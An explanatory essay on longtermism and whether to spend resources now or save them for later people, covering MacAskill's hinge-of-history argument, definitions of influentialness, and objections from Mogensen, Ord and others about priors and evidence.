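# Acting now or leaving it to later people: when to try to improve the long-term future

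## What is the choice between acting now and leaving it to later people?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. People who hold this view can spend money and working hours on that goal now, or they can pass money, knowledge and moral concern on to people who will act later. Waiting fails if the decisive events come early, while acting now is wasteful if later people would have had more to spend and a better idea of how to spend it.

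The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, when people with this concern had no convenient name for it (*'Longtermism'*, 2019). He first used it to mean that the most important thing about what we do today is its effect on the very long run. He now calls that view "strong longtermism". The milder sense is now the usual one, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism in almost the words above.

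Recorded history covers about 5,000 years. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that humanity has more than 200,000 years still to come if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and perhaps a billion if people stay on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) sets out the usual argument for trying to protect that future. Nuclear weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) put all of it at some risk, and governments, donors and researchers can lower the risk. Because nearly everything at stake lies more than a century ahead, even a very small reduction in the risk has a very large expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Greaves and Tarsney point out that this argument supports less than many longtermists believe. It supports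 moving some money and some careers towards reducing a few technological dangers, but leaves open whether anything else people do can predictably improve the distant future.

The argument also needs the premise that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. Economists often discount future welfare instead, and MacAskill mentions a typical rate of 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the welfare of someone alive 500 years from now counts for about one 1,700th as much as ours, and the far future adds almost nothing to the total. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* concedes that even a modest discount rate of this kind would defeat its argument, but replies that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, as did 38 per cent of the economists in a survey of specialists.

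If the premise holds, a delay in itself loses little of the future, since thirty years is 0.015 per cent of 200,000 years. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2022) argues that this creates a presumption in favour of waiting. He reasons that altruists can wait a few centuries by passing their money to younger people who share their values. They lose a tiny proportion of the future they hope to improve, and the money grows in the meantime.

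The possibility of an irreversible event during the delay changes this calculation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that, within thirty years, something permanently settles the future before the altruist acts. Waiting then loses, on average, 10 per cent of the good the altruist could have done, which is more than 600 times the share lost through thirty years of lateness alone. Waiting is better only if acting later would achieve at least 11 per cent more than acting now. Much of the dispute is about how likely such an event is and how large an advantage later people would have.

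Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be such a loss, even if people survived under it for millions of years. MacAskill notes that people often take the term "existential risk" to mean extinction alone.

Most recent writing on timing focuses on one possible turning point, the arrival of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most readers imagine something far too small. On his charts of human empowerment and well-being,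 the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that AGI describes what a system can do, while transformative AI describes its effect on the world. An AGI that its owners never switched on would therefore not be transformative AI.

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably speed up the rest of technology too, and produce a century of progress in less than ten years.

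### What a donor and a researcher could do

A donor with 10 million dollars and a researcher with thirty working years ahead might both want the distant future to go well.

They could work on the dangers directly. The donor pays for AI safety research or pandemic defences, and the researcher does the research. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* offers rough figures, scaled down here to the donor's sum. On the lowest of its three estimates of the number of future lives, 100 trillion, 10 million dollars spent on detecting asteroids saves the equivalent of 3 lives, and the same money spent on health systems to prevent pandemics saves about 2,000. Spent on bednets against malaria, it would save about 2,500 people now. For AI safety the figure is 10 million lives, so on this low estimate the case for direct spending rests almost wholly on AI. The AI figure is also the least certain. It assumes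 that there is a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that a billion dollars would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred, and the paper admits that it has no hard evidence for either assumption. The figure also dates from a time when only one major foundation made the problem a priority, at under 30 million dollars a year, and the first millions in a neglected field usually do more than later ones.

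The donor could instead save, and spend the money (or leave successors to spend it) when better opportunities appear. Greaves and Tarsney warn that somebody may seize the fund, its managers may lose their altruism or their judgement, and people in a richer future may have less acute needs. They still think it very plausible that more saving over very long periods would be an improvement, because so little of it happens now. The researcher can't save unused working years in the same way. The nearest equivalent is what *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020), an article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls career capital. This is roughly the skills and standing that make later work count for more, and most of it is lost when the researcher retires. To benefit people a century from now, the researcher has to turn labour into something that outlasts a career, such as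 findings, students or savings.

Research into what is worth doing is one way to make that conversion. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues that even if nobody today could name a project that helps the distant future more than bednets help people now, a society might still do best to pay for a search for one. The search would have to be one that would probably find such a project, and later governments or donors would have to take notice of the results.

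That gives both of them a reason to spread moral concern, so that more people in later decades care about what the researchers found. MacAskill counts this, like saving, as investment, because it lets people do more later. Spreading moral concern can also aim more directly to improve the values or institutions that a society will go on to keep. Greaves and Tarsney are unsure about this direct approach, because huge numbers of talented people have pushed human values in competing directions for thousands of years, and there is no obvious mechanism that makes an improvement last the way extinction does.

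Or the two could try to slow events down, so that more people have time to decide. The donor might fund campaigns for rules that delay a dangerous technology, and the researcher might help to draft them. They would be acting now in order to leave a decision to others. To show why speed matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to settle his reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with such fast progress, but not that fast progress is worse overall.

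By longtermist calculations, a slowdown loses little of the future's value. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. The loss to people alive now would be more noticeable, since some of them would die of illnesses that faster research would have cured. Spending 10 million dollars would not slow anything unless it changed what governments or companies do.

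### The idea of a decisive time

If every century offered the same chances to shape the future, the growth of savings would largely settle the choice in favour of waiting. Several writers have thought that our century offers more. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan described an "extraordinary moment" in which a species had become able both to wipe itself out and to travel to other planets. He noted that the same technology had produced both powers within a few centuries of a 4.5-billion-year history, so somebody who landed on Earth at a random date would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving at that moment. He concluded that "our leverage on the future is high just now". He called this dangerous period the "time of perils",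 which only some civilisations survive.

Parfit returned to the thought in *On What Matters* (2011) and gave it its usual name, writing "We live during the hinge of history." He based this on the speed of scientific change and the even greater powers it would soon bring. MacAskill also quotes Parfit's conclusion: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, Parfit said it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. If so, he said, the present might be the most critical part of the history of the universe, because only humanity could start a civilisation that spread through the galaxy and lasted for billions of years.

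MacAskill observes that Parfit asserts the claim in his written work without arguing for it. The dates are also loose, since a donor could wait thirty years, or even a hundred, and still give within "the next few centuries". Parfit's remarks count against leaving the matter to the distant future, but they give little guidance on whether to spend the 10 million dollars this year. Later writers have narrowed the period. EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for people interested in effective charity, lists Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky among those who endorse the idea, and Karnofsky uses the phrase "most important century".

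MacAskill finds two reasons that might support such a view. The first is that the risk of extinction may be unusually high for a limited time, until people grow wiser or spread beyond one planet. The second is lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become very hard to change for an extremely long time. Lock-in would most likely come about through AI more capable than any human. The two reasons call for different work, because a donor worried about lock-in cares which values prevail at the end of the period as well as whether humanity survives it.

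### Which period to influence, and when to spend

80,000 Hours uses the name "patient longtermism" for the view that the crucial moment for action is probably in the future, so the main task today is to prepare for it. "Urgent" longtermists think the crucial moment is now or very near. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that the period someone hopes to influence is a separate matter from when they should spend their money, so it does not follow that patient longtermists should save and urgent ones should spend.

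His main reason is that much of what longtermists call spending is investment. A grant that trains a researcher or pays for a book leaves the donor poorer, but it may leave more money and more people devoted to the cause twenty years on. By Cotton-Barratt's estimate, longtermism had gathered resources far faster than the stock market had grown over the previous two decades. All four combinations of aim and timing therefore make sense:

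| | Spend now | Hold the money for now |
|---|---|---|
| To affect the next twenty years | Pay for AI safety work or pandemic defences | Keep cash ready for an opening that appears suddenly |
| To affect later centuries | Improve voting systems or education, or build a movement | Invest for successors |

Cotton-Barratt favoured spending a little more under either view, but he was slightly more sympathetic to saving by urgent donors than by patient ones, because the two have different opportunities. Imagine a project that returns 100,000 times its cost after a century, or about 12 per cent a year. A patient donor should fund it at once, but an urgent donor who expects the critical years to fall in the 2030s should refuse, because the return would come decades too late. He thought slow projects of this general kind, such as reducing corruption or improving political debate, were short of money,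 so patient donors had plenty to spend on. Urgent donors had fewer good opportunities left because other funders were already taking many of the best ones for reducing near-term risks, and a reserve would be valuable if a new one came up at short notice. For urgent donors, "saving" means holding money for a few years within the critical period, not endowing a fund for future centuries.

He did not think either recommendation was robust, and the comparison with the stock market needs care. Fast growth in a young movement cannot last. If the movement would eventually reach the same size no matter when it was founded, an early grant only makes it grow sooner. However many people the grant recruits, it is an investment in the relevant sense only if they keep sharing the donor's aims and judge at least as well as the donor would have.

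In practice, the two camps disagree less than their names suggest. According to 80,000 Hours, everyone who takes the patient view seriously still wants to spend some money on today's most pressing threats, usually AI and other existential risks. Work on present problems also attracts people to a movement, so patient donors may fund it even if they expect the decisive moment to come much later.

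## What does it mean for one period to have more influence than another?

Patient and urgent longtermists disagree about when the decisive moment will come, but a moment can be decisive in several senses. The twentieth century may have mattered more to the course of history than the seventeenth, yet an altruist with a fixed sum to spend might have changed more in the seventeenth, when a fifth as many people were alive.

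MacAskill therefore defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that one person can do then by directly spending a unit of resources, such as money or work, instead of investing it. In his earlier essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he imagines sending one extra unit of resources to a longtermist in either 1700 or 2000, on condition that the recipient spends it on direct work. The more influential year is the one we would rather send it to. Currencies rarely last that long, so MacAskill suggests a megajoule of stored energy as the unit, which could be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

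A period can be influential because opportunities to do good are cheap, since influence is measured by how much good each unit of resources does. MacAskill imagines nations and companies bidding at auction for other solar systems. If most bidders cared little about benefits that would take a very long time to arrive, longtermists could buy huge influence over the future at a low price. He compares this with the Louisiana Purchase, in which the United States paid 15 million dollars for land that now makes up 23 per cent of its territory.

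Influence also varies between people alive at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic can't take up the opportunities open to a rich foundation. MacAskill therefore applies his measure to "person-times", each a particular person at a particular time. A donor with no good opportunities this year might do better to give the money to someone alive now who has them than to save it for the next century.

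### Pivotal times and influential times

MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but no way of finding out about it. He calls such a time pivotal, but it was not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into a large amount of expected good. Our own period might not be influential either, because it offers no outstanding opportunities or because we don't understand the ones it offers. Future people might have worse opportunities than we do and still be more influential because they know how to use them.

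The 2019 essay lists several past periods that may have been pivotal, including the Axial Age, when people had a chance to influence what became the major world religions, and the period around the Philadelphia Convention, which drew up the US constitution. MacAskill thinks that people at nearly all of these times knew too little to recognise their chance or use it. He allows a possible exception for some of the American founders. John Adams, later the second president, wrote that the country's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", so it was vital that they begin well.

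People today may be unable to influence an event even if they know it will be decisive. In a reply to comments on the essay, MacAskill describes a lock-in that is likely to happen but that only later people could affect. In that case, we should save our resources for them. A donor who expects AI to settle the long-term future has a reason to call the present pivotal. But before spending $10 million on AI safety, the donor also needs some reason to think the money would improve the outcome.

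An unused opportunity still counts toward a person's influence. Suppose someone in 1910 knew what Hitler would do, could have discouraged him from entering politics, and chose not to. MacAskill classes this person as highly influential, although they changed nothing, because he measures influence by how much good a person could do.

### When a successor would choose better

We don't know what people in 2100 will believe, so we have to use our own probabilities to estimate the expected good of their spending. We can still account for the possibility that they will know better than we do. MacAskill does this by using the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before.

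In his example, a donor has one unit of resources. The right decision about how to use it would do one unit of good and the wrong decision would do none. The donor thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of choosing rightly, but some new evidence would raise this to 80 per cent.

Deciding now: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Deciding with the evidence: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The evidence is worth 0.2 units of good, so the donor should give up as much as 0.2 units to get it. The calculation is the same if the donor learns nothing and hands the resources to a successor who has an 80 per cent chance of choosing correctly. The donor only has to think that the successor is more likely to be right. The donor doesn't have to know what the successor will decide, and might disagree with the decision if told it today.

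Handing over the choice might carry a risk that the money never arrives. A 25 per cent risk would reduce the successor's expected 0.8 units to 0.6, leaving the donor no reason to prefer either course. A 10 per cent risk would leave 0.72 units, so the donor should still pass the money on.

The example assumes that a wrong decision only wastes the money. If a wrong decision instead did 1 unit of harm, the donor's expected result would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the successor's would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The advantage of handing over would double to 0.4 units, and the donor should hand over the money as long as the risk of losing it is below two in three. People who fear that well-meant interventions often backfire therefore have more reason to wait than people who fear only waste.

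Successors may also face different options. MacAskill supposes that the donor's best option today does 1 unit of good, while a particular future person's best option is equally likely to do 2 units or 0.5. The expected value of the future option is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the donor should pass the resources on. If the chance of the better option were 10 per cent, the expected value would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the donor should spend the resources now. Spending now and passing the resources on are equally good when the chance is one in three.

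A successor can have better judgement but worse options. Suppose the successor chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, as before, but the best option available by then is worth 0.65 units on average. The successor's expected result is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 units, which is less than the 0.6 units the donor could expect from deciding now, so the donor should spend now despite having worse judgement.

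MacAskill admits that it is somewhat cold-hearted to think of future people, including our later selves, as machines for converting resources into good outcomes. The percentages are made up, and the example can't show that later people would choose better. MacAskill thinks they would, mainly because knowledge has grown so much in the past.

### The full and the restricted hinge claims

MacAskill uses his definition to state the hinge of history claim precisely. In its full form, the claim is that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. "Among the most influential" could mean in the top million, and the total would be astronomical if civilisation went on to settle other stars. In 2022 he argued that the claim was quite unlikely, chiefly because so few of those people could be in the top million, but in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the next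 five or ten years "really are a special time".

This claim is stronger than Parfit's, which is about the next few centuries. MacAskill made it stronger on purpose, because a donor would have reason to save whether the most influential time is a hundred years away or a thousand. The donor has reason to spend now only if our own lifetimes are far more influential than the times after we die.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that the full claim leaves out the danger that first led people to speak of a hinge. If we knew that an astronomical number of people would come after us, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, and lowering the risk of extinction this century would not be urgent.

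MacAskill partly allows for this. He suggests that Parfit would have accepted that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, then we are among the most influential people ever. Mogensen instead proposes requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical. A 10 per cent chance of a trillion trillion successors would meet that condition, even with a 90 per cent chance of early extinction. This change greatly affects how probable the hinge claim is.

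The restricted claim compares us only with the people who will live over the next thousand years, a group that may number in the billions or hundreds of billions. It came out of a comment Greg Lewis made on the 2019 essay. He pointed out that a donor need only compare the present with times to which they could send resources. Nobody can send money back to 1600, and hardly any fund could last for a million years. MacAskill accepts that this is the comparison that matters for deciding what to do.

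MacAskill still thinks the full claim is worth examining. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have described a future in which the first AI far more intelligent than humans determines everything afterwards. If they are right, the people who influence its creation are among the most influential who will ever live, so anyone who rejects the full claim must also reject their account. MacAskill adds that we can't be certain a fund would fail within a thousand years. A fund that lasted longer might own a significant fraction of the world's wealth, so even a small chance of lasting that long could have great expected value.

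The restricted claim does not by itself settle whether to spend or save, because saving could be right even if we are the most influential people of the millennium. MacAskill calculates that money growing at 5 per cent a year after inflation would be worth about 17,000 times as much after 200 years. If people living then were only a thousandth as influential as we are, money saved for them would still do about 17 times as much good as money spent today, provided that the fund survived and that large sums did as much good per unit as small ones.

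Spending now could also be right even if the claim is false. If the most influential people of the millennium lived 500 years from now, but no fund could last more than 50 years, their influence would be no reason for us to save. And comparing centuries doesn't help a donor choose between giving this year and giving in five years.

### Whose beliefs count, and what counts as spending

MacAskill's claim that influentialness has risen with knowledge raises a problem about whose beliefs to use when measuring it. Mogensen points out that if we calculate with our own probabilities, as MacAskill tells us to, the ignorance of people in 1600 does not reduce the good they could have done, but only prevented them from knowing about it. Their moral mistakes made them less likely to choose the best option, but did not remove that option. If MacAskill wants past ignorance to lower past influence, he seems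 to need to use the beliefs of people at the time.

Mogensen suggests a solution. We first ask what people at the time would have chosen, given their own factual and moral beliefs, if they had tried to do as much good as possible. We then use our own beliefs to estimate how much good that choice would have done.

This gives the right answers in MacAskill's cases. The hunter-gatherer has little influence, because even with the best intentions he would probably have used his resources for something else. The person who could have stopped Hitler has a lot, because a real attempt to do good would have included stopping him. To exclude investment, we also have to imagine people wanting to do good specifically by direct spending. Mogensen finds this a somewhat unnatural aim to attribute to anyone in the past, but not obviously a fatal problem.

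He thinks the distinction between spending and investment causes a deeper problem. MacAskill counts as investment both saving and time spent recruiting impartial altruists, people who want to do good for everyone alike. Yet in discussing what an educated European could have achieved in 1600, MacAskill gives changing the values of the time, perhaps through religious institutions, as a possible example of direct spending. Recruiting altruists is also a way of changing lasting values.

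Mogensen concedes that there is no strict contradiction, since someone could persuade a society to abolish torture in its courts without making anybody an impartial altruist. But he sees no good reason to treat the two kinds of persuasion differently. It would be just as odd to count time spent recruiting altruists as investment but not money spent on it, or to exclude work that gave existing altruists more power without adding to their number.

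Which period has more influence depends heavily on what counts as investment, because the definition leaves investment out. Earlier people shape the opportunities, abilities and aims of everyone who comes after them, so it is surprising that later people could have more influence. Mogensen thinks MacAskill's claim can be true only because this shaping counts as investment and is therefore excluded.

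Longtermists can't define investment as anything aimed at the distant future and spending as anything aimed at an immediate benefit. Nearly everything they do aims at the distant future, so nearly all of it would count as investment, including work to prevent extinction. They would then have to conclude that investment should come first, without looking at any evidence about how influential the present is. MacAskill's presumption in favour of waiting is weaker, since evidence could overturn it.

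### The level of good and the margin over saving

Even with a clear line, we could compare two dates by how much good direct spending does at each, or by how much more good it does than investing. Mogensen thinks MacAskill's argument from history relies on the first comparison. Educated Europeans in 1600 had poor opportunities to improve the distant future by direct spending, but they probably had poor opportunities to do so by investing too. Anyone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to know the difference between how much good each would do.

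Mogensen imagines that spending and investing have always done equal good, and that the good done by both has risen over time. The trend would then not support saving. The case for saving can be weaker still, even if spending does more good in each century than in the one before. Suppose that wars and confiscation are so common that each unit saved is worth, on average, only half a unit a century later, even after growth.

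| Year | Good done by spending one unit | Good done by saving it for a century | Advantage of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 1900 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 2000 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The figure for saving in 1800 is half of the 15 units of good that spending a whole unit in 1900 would do. The last row assumes that spending a unit in 2100 will do 25 units of good. Saving for two centuries would be worse than saving for one, because only a quarter of a unit would remain.

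In this example, spending is better than saving at every date, even though influentialness doubles between 1800 and 2000. Somebody who looked only at the level of influentialness might expect the rise to continue and wrongly advise people to pass their money on. If savings doubled each century instead, a unit saved in 1800 would do 30 units of good, one saved in 1900 would do 40, and one saved in 2000 would do 50. Saving would then be better every time, although the figures for spending would be the same.

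It is clearest to keep influentialness as a measure of level, and to work out the margin separately. On Mogensen's repaired reading, the influentialness of a time is the expected good, by our present estimate, that a unit of resources would do if a person trying to do good spent it directly at that time, acting on what people then know. Spending now is better than saving if, for every later date to which resources could be sent,

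influentialness now > units expected to arrive for each unit saved × influentialness at the later date.

The expected number of units that reach the later period depends on growth, theft, changes of aim and the chance that nobody is left to receive them. The comparison works for sums small enough that each further unit does about as much good as the last. For larger sums, MacAskill relies on a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which influentialness is separate from the amount spent and from the rate at which further spending becomes less effective.

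One way to distinguish spending from investment is by how the good comes about. A donor is investing if the good depends on someone who shares the donor's aims deciding later how to use money, knowledge or support. Saving, recruiting altruists and researching what is worth doing are all investments. If the good can follow without such a decision, the donor is spending directly, even if most of the benefit arrives thousands of years later. Examples are preventing a deadly pandemic and persuading a society to give up torture. A grant that makes an AI system safer and also trains a researcher who will later choose other projects is part spending and part investment, and a donor has to estimate the value of each part.

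## How unlikely is it that we live at the most influential time?

MacAskill's main argument against the hinge claim needs no facts about AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons. He treats "we are among the most influential people who will ever live" like any other claim to be exceptional, and begins from how rarely such claims are true. The argument has three premises:

1. Before looking at evidence about our own time, we should think ourselves no more likely than anyone else to be among the most influential people.
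2. If civilisation lasts, so many people will live that this starting probability is tiny.
3. The evidence that our time is special is too weak to outweigh it.

A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence. MacAskill bases his prior on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers. For example, a Scot with no evidence about how funny they are should think they have a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest of Scotland's 5.4 million people.

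The second premise depends on how many people are still to come. If civilisation lasted another billion years on Earth, with only a billion people in each century (a tenth of the present level), there would be ten thousand trillion future people. If it also settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there would be a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill's more cautious figure of a hundred trillion people to come still gives a prior of one in a hundred million, roughly the chance of winning a lottery.

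Philosophers disagree about whether to add a further rule, the self-indication assumption, which makes worlds with many people more probable from the start. MacAskill accepts that rule, but his argument works with or without it because the hinge claim already assumes a huge population.

### How strong the evidence would have to be

A low prior does not settle the matter, since good evidence can overcome it. The Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours a claim:

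Bayes factor = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards. (A footnote in MacAskill's paper defines the Bayes factor as the final odds themselves, but his calculations use the ratio given here.)

A prior of one in 100 million means odds of about 1 to 100 million, and a probability of one in ten means odds of 1 to 9, so moving from the first to the second takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. He compares it with a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance, p = 0.05. Under reasonable assumptions, such a trial has a Bayes factor of about 3, which would raise one in 100 million to three in 100 million. Even a factor of 100, which statisticians call "decisive", would raise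 it only to one in a million.

For the Bayes factor to be 10 million, people at other times would have to have evidence like ours less than once in 10 million cases, even if people at the most influential time were certain to have it. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suggests a far higher rate, because the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars might all have looked decisive to people at the time. If just one century in a hundred gave people evidence that seemed this strong, the Bayes factor would be at most 100.

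MacAskill doubts that the arguments for a hinge deserve much more weight than the trial. When he wrote his paper in 2020, they were informal and about future events, and few outside critics had examined them closely. There is now much more data on the pace of AI progress, but fast progress alone doesn't show that one generation will settle everything.

### Why the claim is "fishy"

We often rightly believe things that had a tiny prior probability. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the chance of getting that exact sequence was about one in 10^68, yet you believe what you see. But if the cards came out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. Even if you had thought there was only a one in a million chance that the pack was unshuffled, that would still be far more likely than a shuffled pack coming out in perfect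 order.

MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if it is improbable and something else could plausibly explain why it seems true. He thinks the hinge claim is fishy, like the ordered pack, because bad reasoning could explain why it seems true. If bad reasoning had a one in a thousand chance of making an ordinary time look like the hinge, that chance would be 100,000 times the cautious prior.

MacAskill suspects that several biases lead us to overestimate how influential our own time is. Events around us are more vivid than those of the past or the future. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in ten thousand ages" and unify the world. People who want governments to take extinction seriously, as MacAskill does, may also overstate the danger without meaning to. And people have often overestimated the dangers of new technology; his examples include trains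 and bicycles. He thinks these biases should make us slow to move away from the prior, though he doesn't think pointing to them is enough to dismiss an argument.

A commenter on the 2019 essay gave examples of the opposite mistake, in which people overlook the importance of their own time. Lucretius and, about 1,800 years later, Isaac Newton noticed that people had recently invented many things. Both thought this was because the human race was young, and denied that progress was unusually fast in their own day. MacAskill replied that such cases don't make the hinge claim probable. They show that people sometimes fail to notice an important time, but a low prior and frequent false alarms are still reasons to doubt the claim.

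### When the number of future people is uncertain

The tiny prior assumes that a vast number of people will follow us. Mogensen's version of the hinge claim assumes only that the expected number is vast, so humanity might still go extinct early. Mogensen shows that it is a mistake to keep MacAskill's method and divide by the expected number of people.

Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew that N was n, the self-sampling assumption would give us a 1/n chance of being among the million most influential. If we don't know N, we have to work out this chance for each possible value and average the results, weighting each by its probability:

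P(among the top million) = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

The expected value of 1/N, written E(1/N), can be very different from 1/E(N). Suppose N is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000. Then E(1/N) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.5, while 1/E(N) is 1/500.5, or about 0.002. The figures differ because E(1/N) depends mostly on the chance that the population is small, while E(N) depends mostly on the chance that it is large.

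Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case N is 7,700. If we give the other 90 per cent to MacAskill's trillion trillion people, the prior is

0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10^18 ≈ 0.000013

or about one in 77,000. This is thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

William Kiely had made a similar point in the comments on the 2019 essay, using centuries instead of people. If this century has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, it must have at least a 10 per cent chance of being the most influential one left. If humanity otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries, the prior is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 10.09 per cent. Dividing 1 by the expected number of centuries, about 900, gives only 0.11 per cent.

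MacAskill admitted to Kiely that he had averaged wrongly, but the correction doesn't affect the claim he cares about most. Almost all of Mogensen's figure of one in 77,000 comes from the possibility that nobody lives after us. The probability that we have a vast future and are also among its million most influential people is still about one in a million trillion. MacAskill thought it reasonable to consider only vast futures, because being the most influential person in a small population matters much less.

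Kiely replied that whether the future is vast may depend on us. If people today could prevent extinction but failed to try, the future would be short, so MacAskill would exclude this case even though acting now could have achieved an enormous amount. That fits poorly with his own definition, which counts unused opportunities as influence. Kiely's reply seems right where people could have prevented the extinction. But if an unstoppable asteroid made us the last generation, we would be the most influential people left only because there was nobody else, and that would give a donor no reason to spend now.

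Mogensen also considers whether comparing ourselves with past people could justify a low prior again. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential is at most one in 100,000. But a donor can't send money to the past, and MacAskill himself believes that we have more influence than anyone before us.

### A prior that favours early times

Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, thinks MacAskill chose the wrong prior. In a comment on the 2019 essay, he argued that the probability of being the most influential century should be lower for later centuries, because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or locks in its values in one century, no later century can be decisive.

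Ord supposes that such an event has the same chance of happening in every century, but that we have no idea what that chance is. Laplace's law of succession treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, then lowers the estimate with each century that passes without the event. After n such centuries, the chance that the event happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance is about one in 2,000. Ord prefers a slightly different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives 1/(2n + 2), or about one in 4,000.

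He also thinks we should measure history by the number of lives, because far more people live in a modern century than in an ancient one. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. The next century then counts as about a twentieth of history so far, and the two rules give chances of about 5 and 2.5 per cent.

The same choice of unit affects a popular form of the base-rate argument. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer calls it an "extraordinary claim" that we live at a special time. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* quotes his calculation, which compares a 100-year lifespan with 300,000 years of human existence. The lifespan is one part in 3,000 of that period, but a modern lifetime would be a much larger share if he counted people instead of years.

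MacAskill objected that, under Ord's prior, the first person ever to live would have to give themselves a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person in history, even if they expected billions of successors. He also objected that the probabilities don't sum to 1. If there were only ever three people, their chances of being the most influential would sum to 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4, although one of them must be. Finally, he objected that the answer depends on when we start counting. If we started with the industrial revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, Laplace's rule would give the next century a chance of more than one in five.

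Ord replied that he would not use this prior for strength, since one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from coming later. He also argued that a tiny probability of this century being the most influential one left implies a tiny probability of extinction this century, because if this century were the last, it could easily be the most influential one left. He found it suspicious that anyone could almost rule out extinction in the next hundred years without examining the dangers.

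Ord's own prior fits history badly, because by Laplace's rule there was only a one in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a decisive event. Ord conceded that this "reflects poorly on the prior". He also accepted that someone who started with a range of priors would shift towards those with a low risk per century, which might remove most of the advantage he claimed for early times.

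Neither prior seems right as it stands. MacAskill said he was sympathetic to giving early people a higher chance of influence, but thought Ord's version went too far. Another commenter assumed a long future and averaged over several simple patterns in which influence might rise, fall, peak or stay level. This gave a probability of more than 50 per cent that the most influential moment was in the past, and 2 per cent that it would come in the next ten centuries. Spreading the 2 per cent evenly gives this century 0.2 per cent, which is small but far higher than one in a hundred million.

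### Being early and being influential

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that most of the coincidence is that we live so early. Suppose a trillion trillion people will live. The chance of being among roughly the first 100 billion is one in 10 trillion. If the million most influential people all belong to that early group, a random member of the group has a one in 100,000 chance of being one of them. Multiplying the two chances gives MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion, and thirteen of its eighteen factors of ten come from being early.

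If humanity has a vast future, we certainly live near its beginning, because we know roughly how many people came before us. Someone who finds this too great a coincidence should doubt that the future will be long, rather than that early people have great influence. We can't use self-sampling to find out whether they do, because their influence depends on how events in one period affect later ones.

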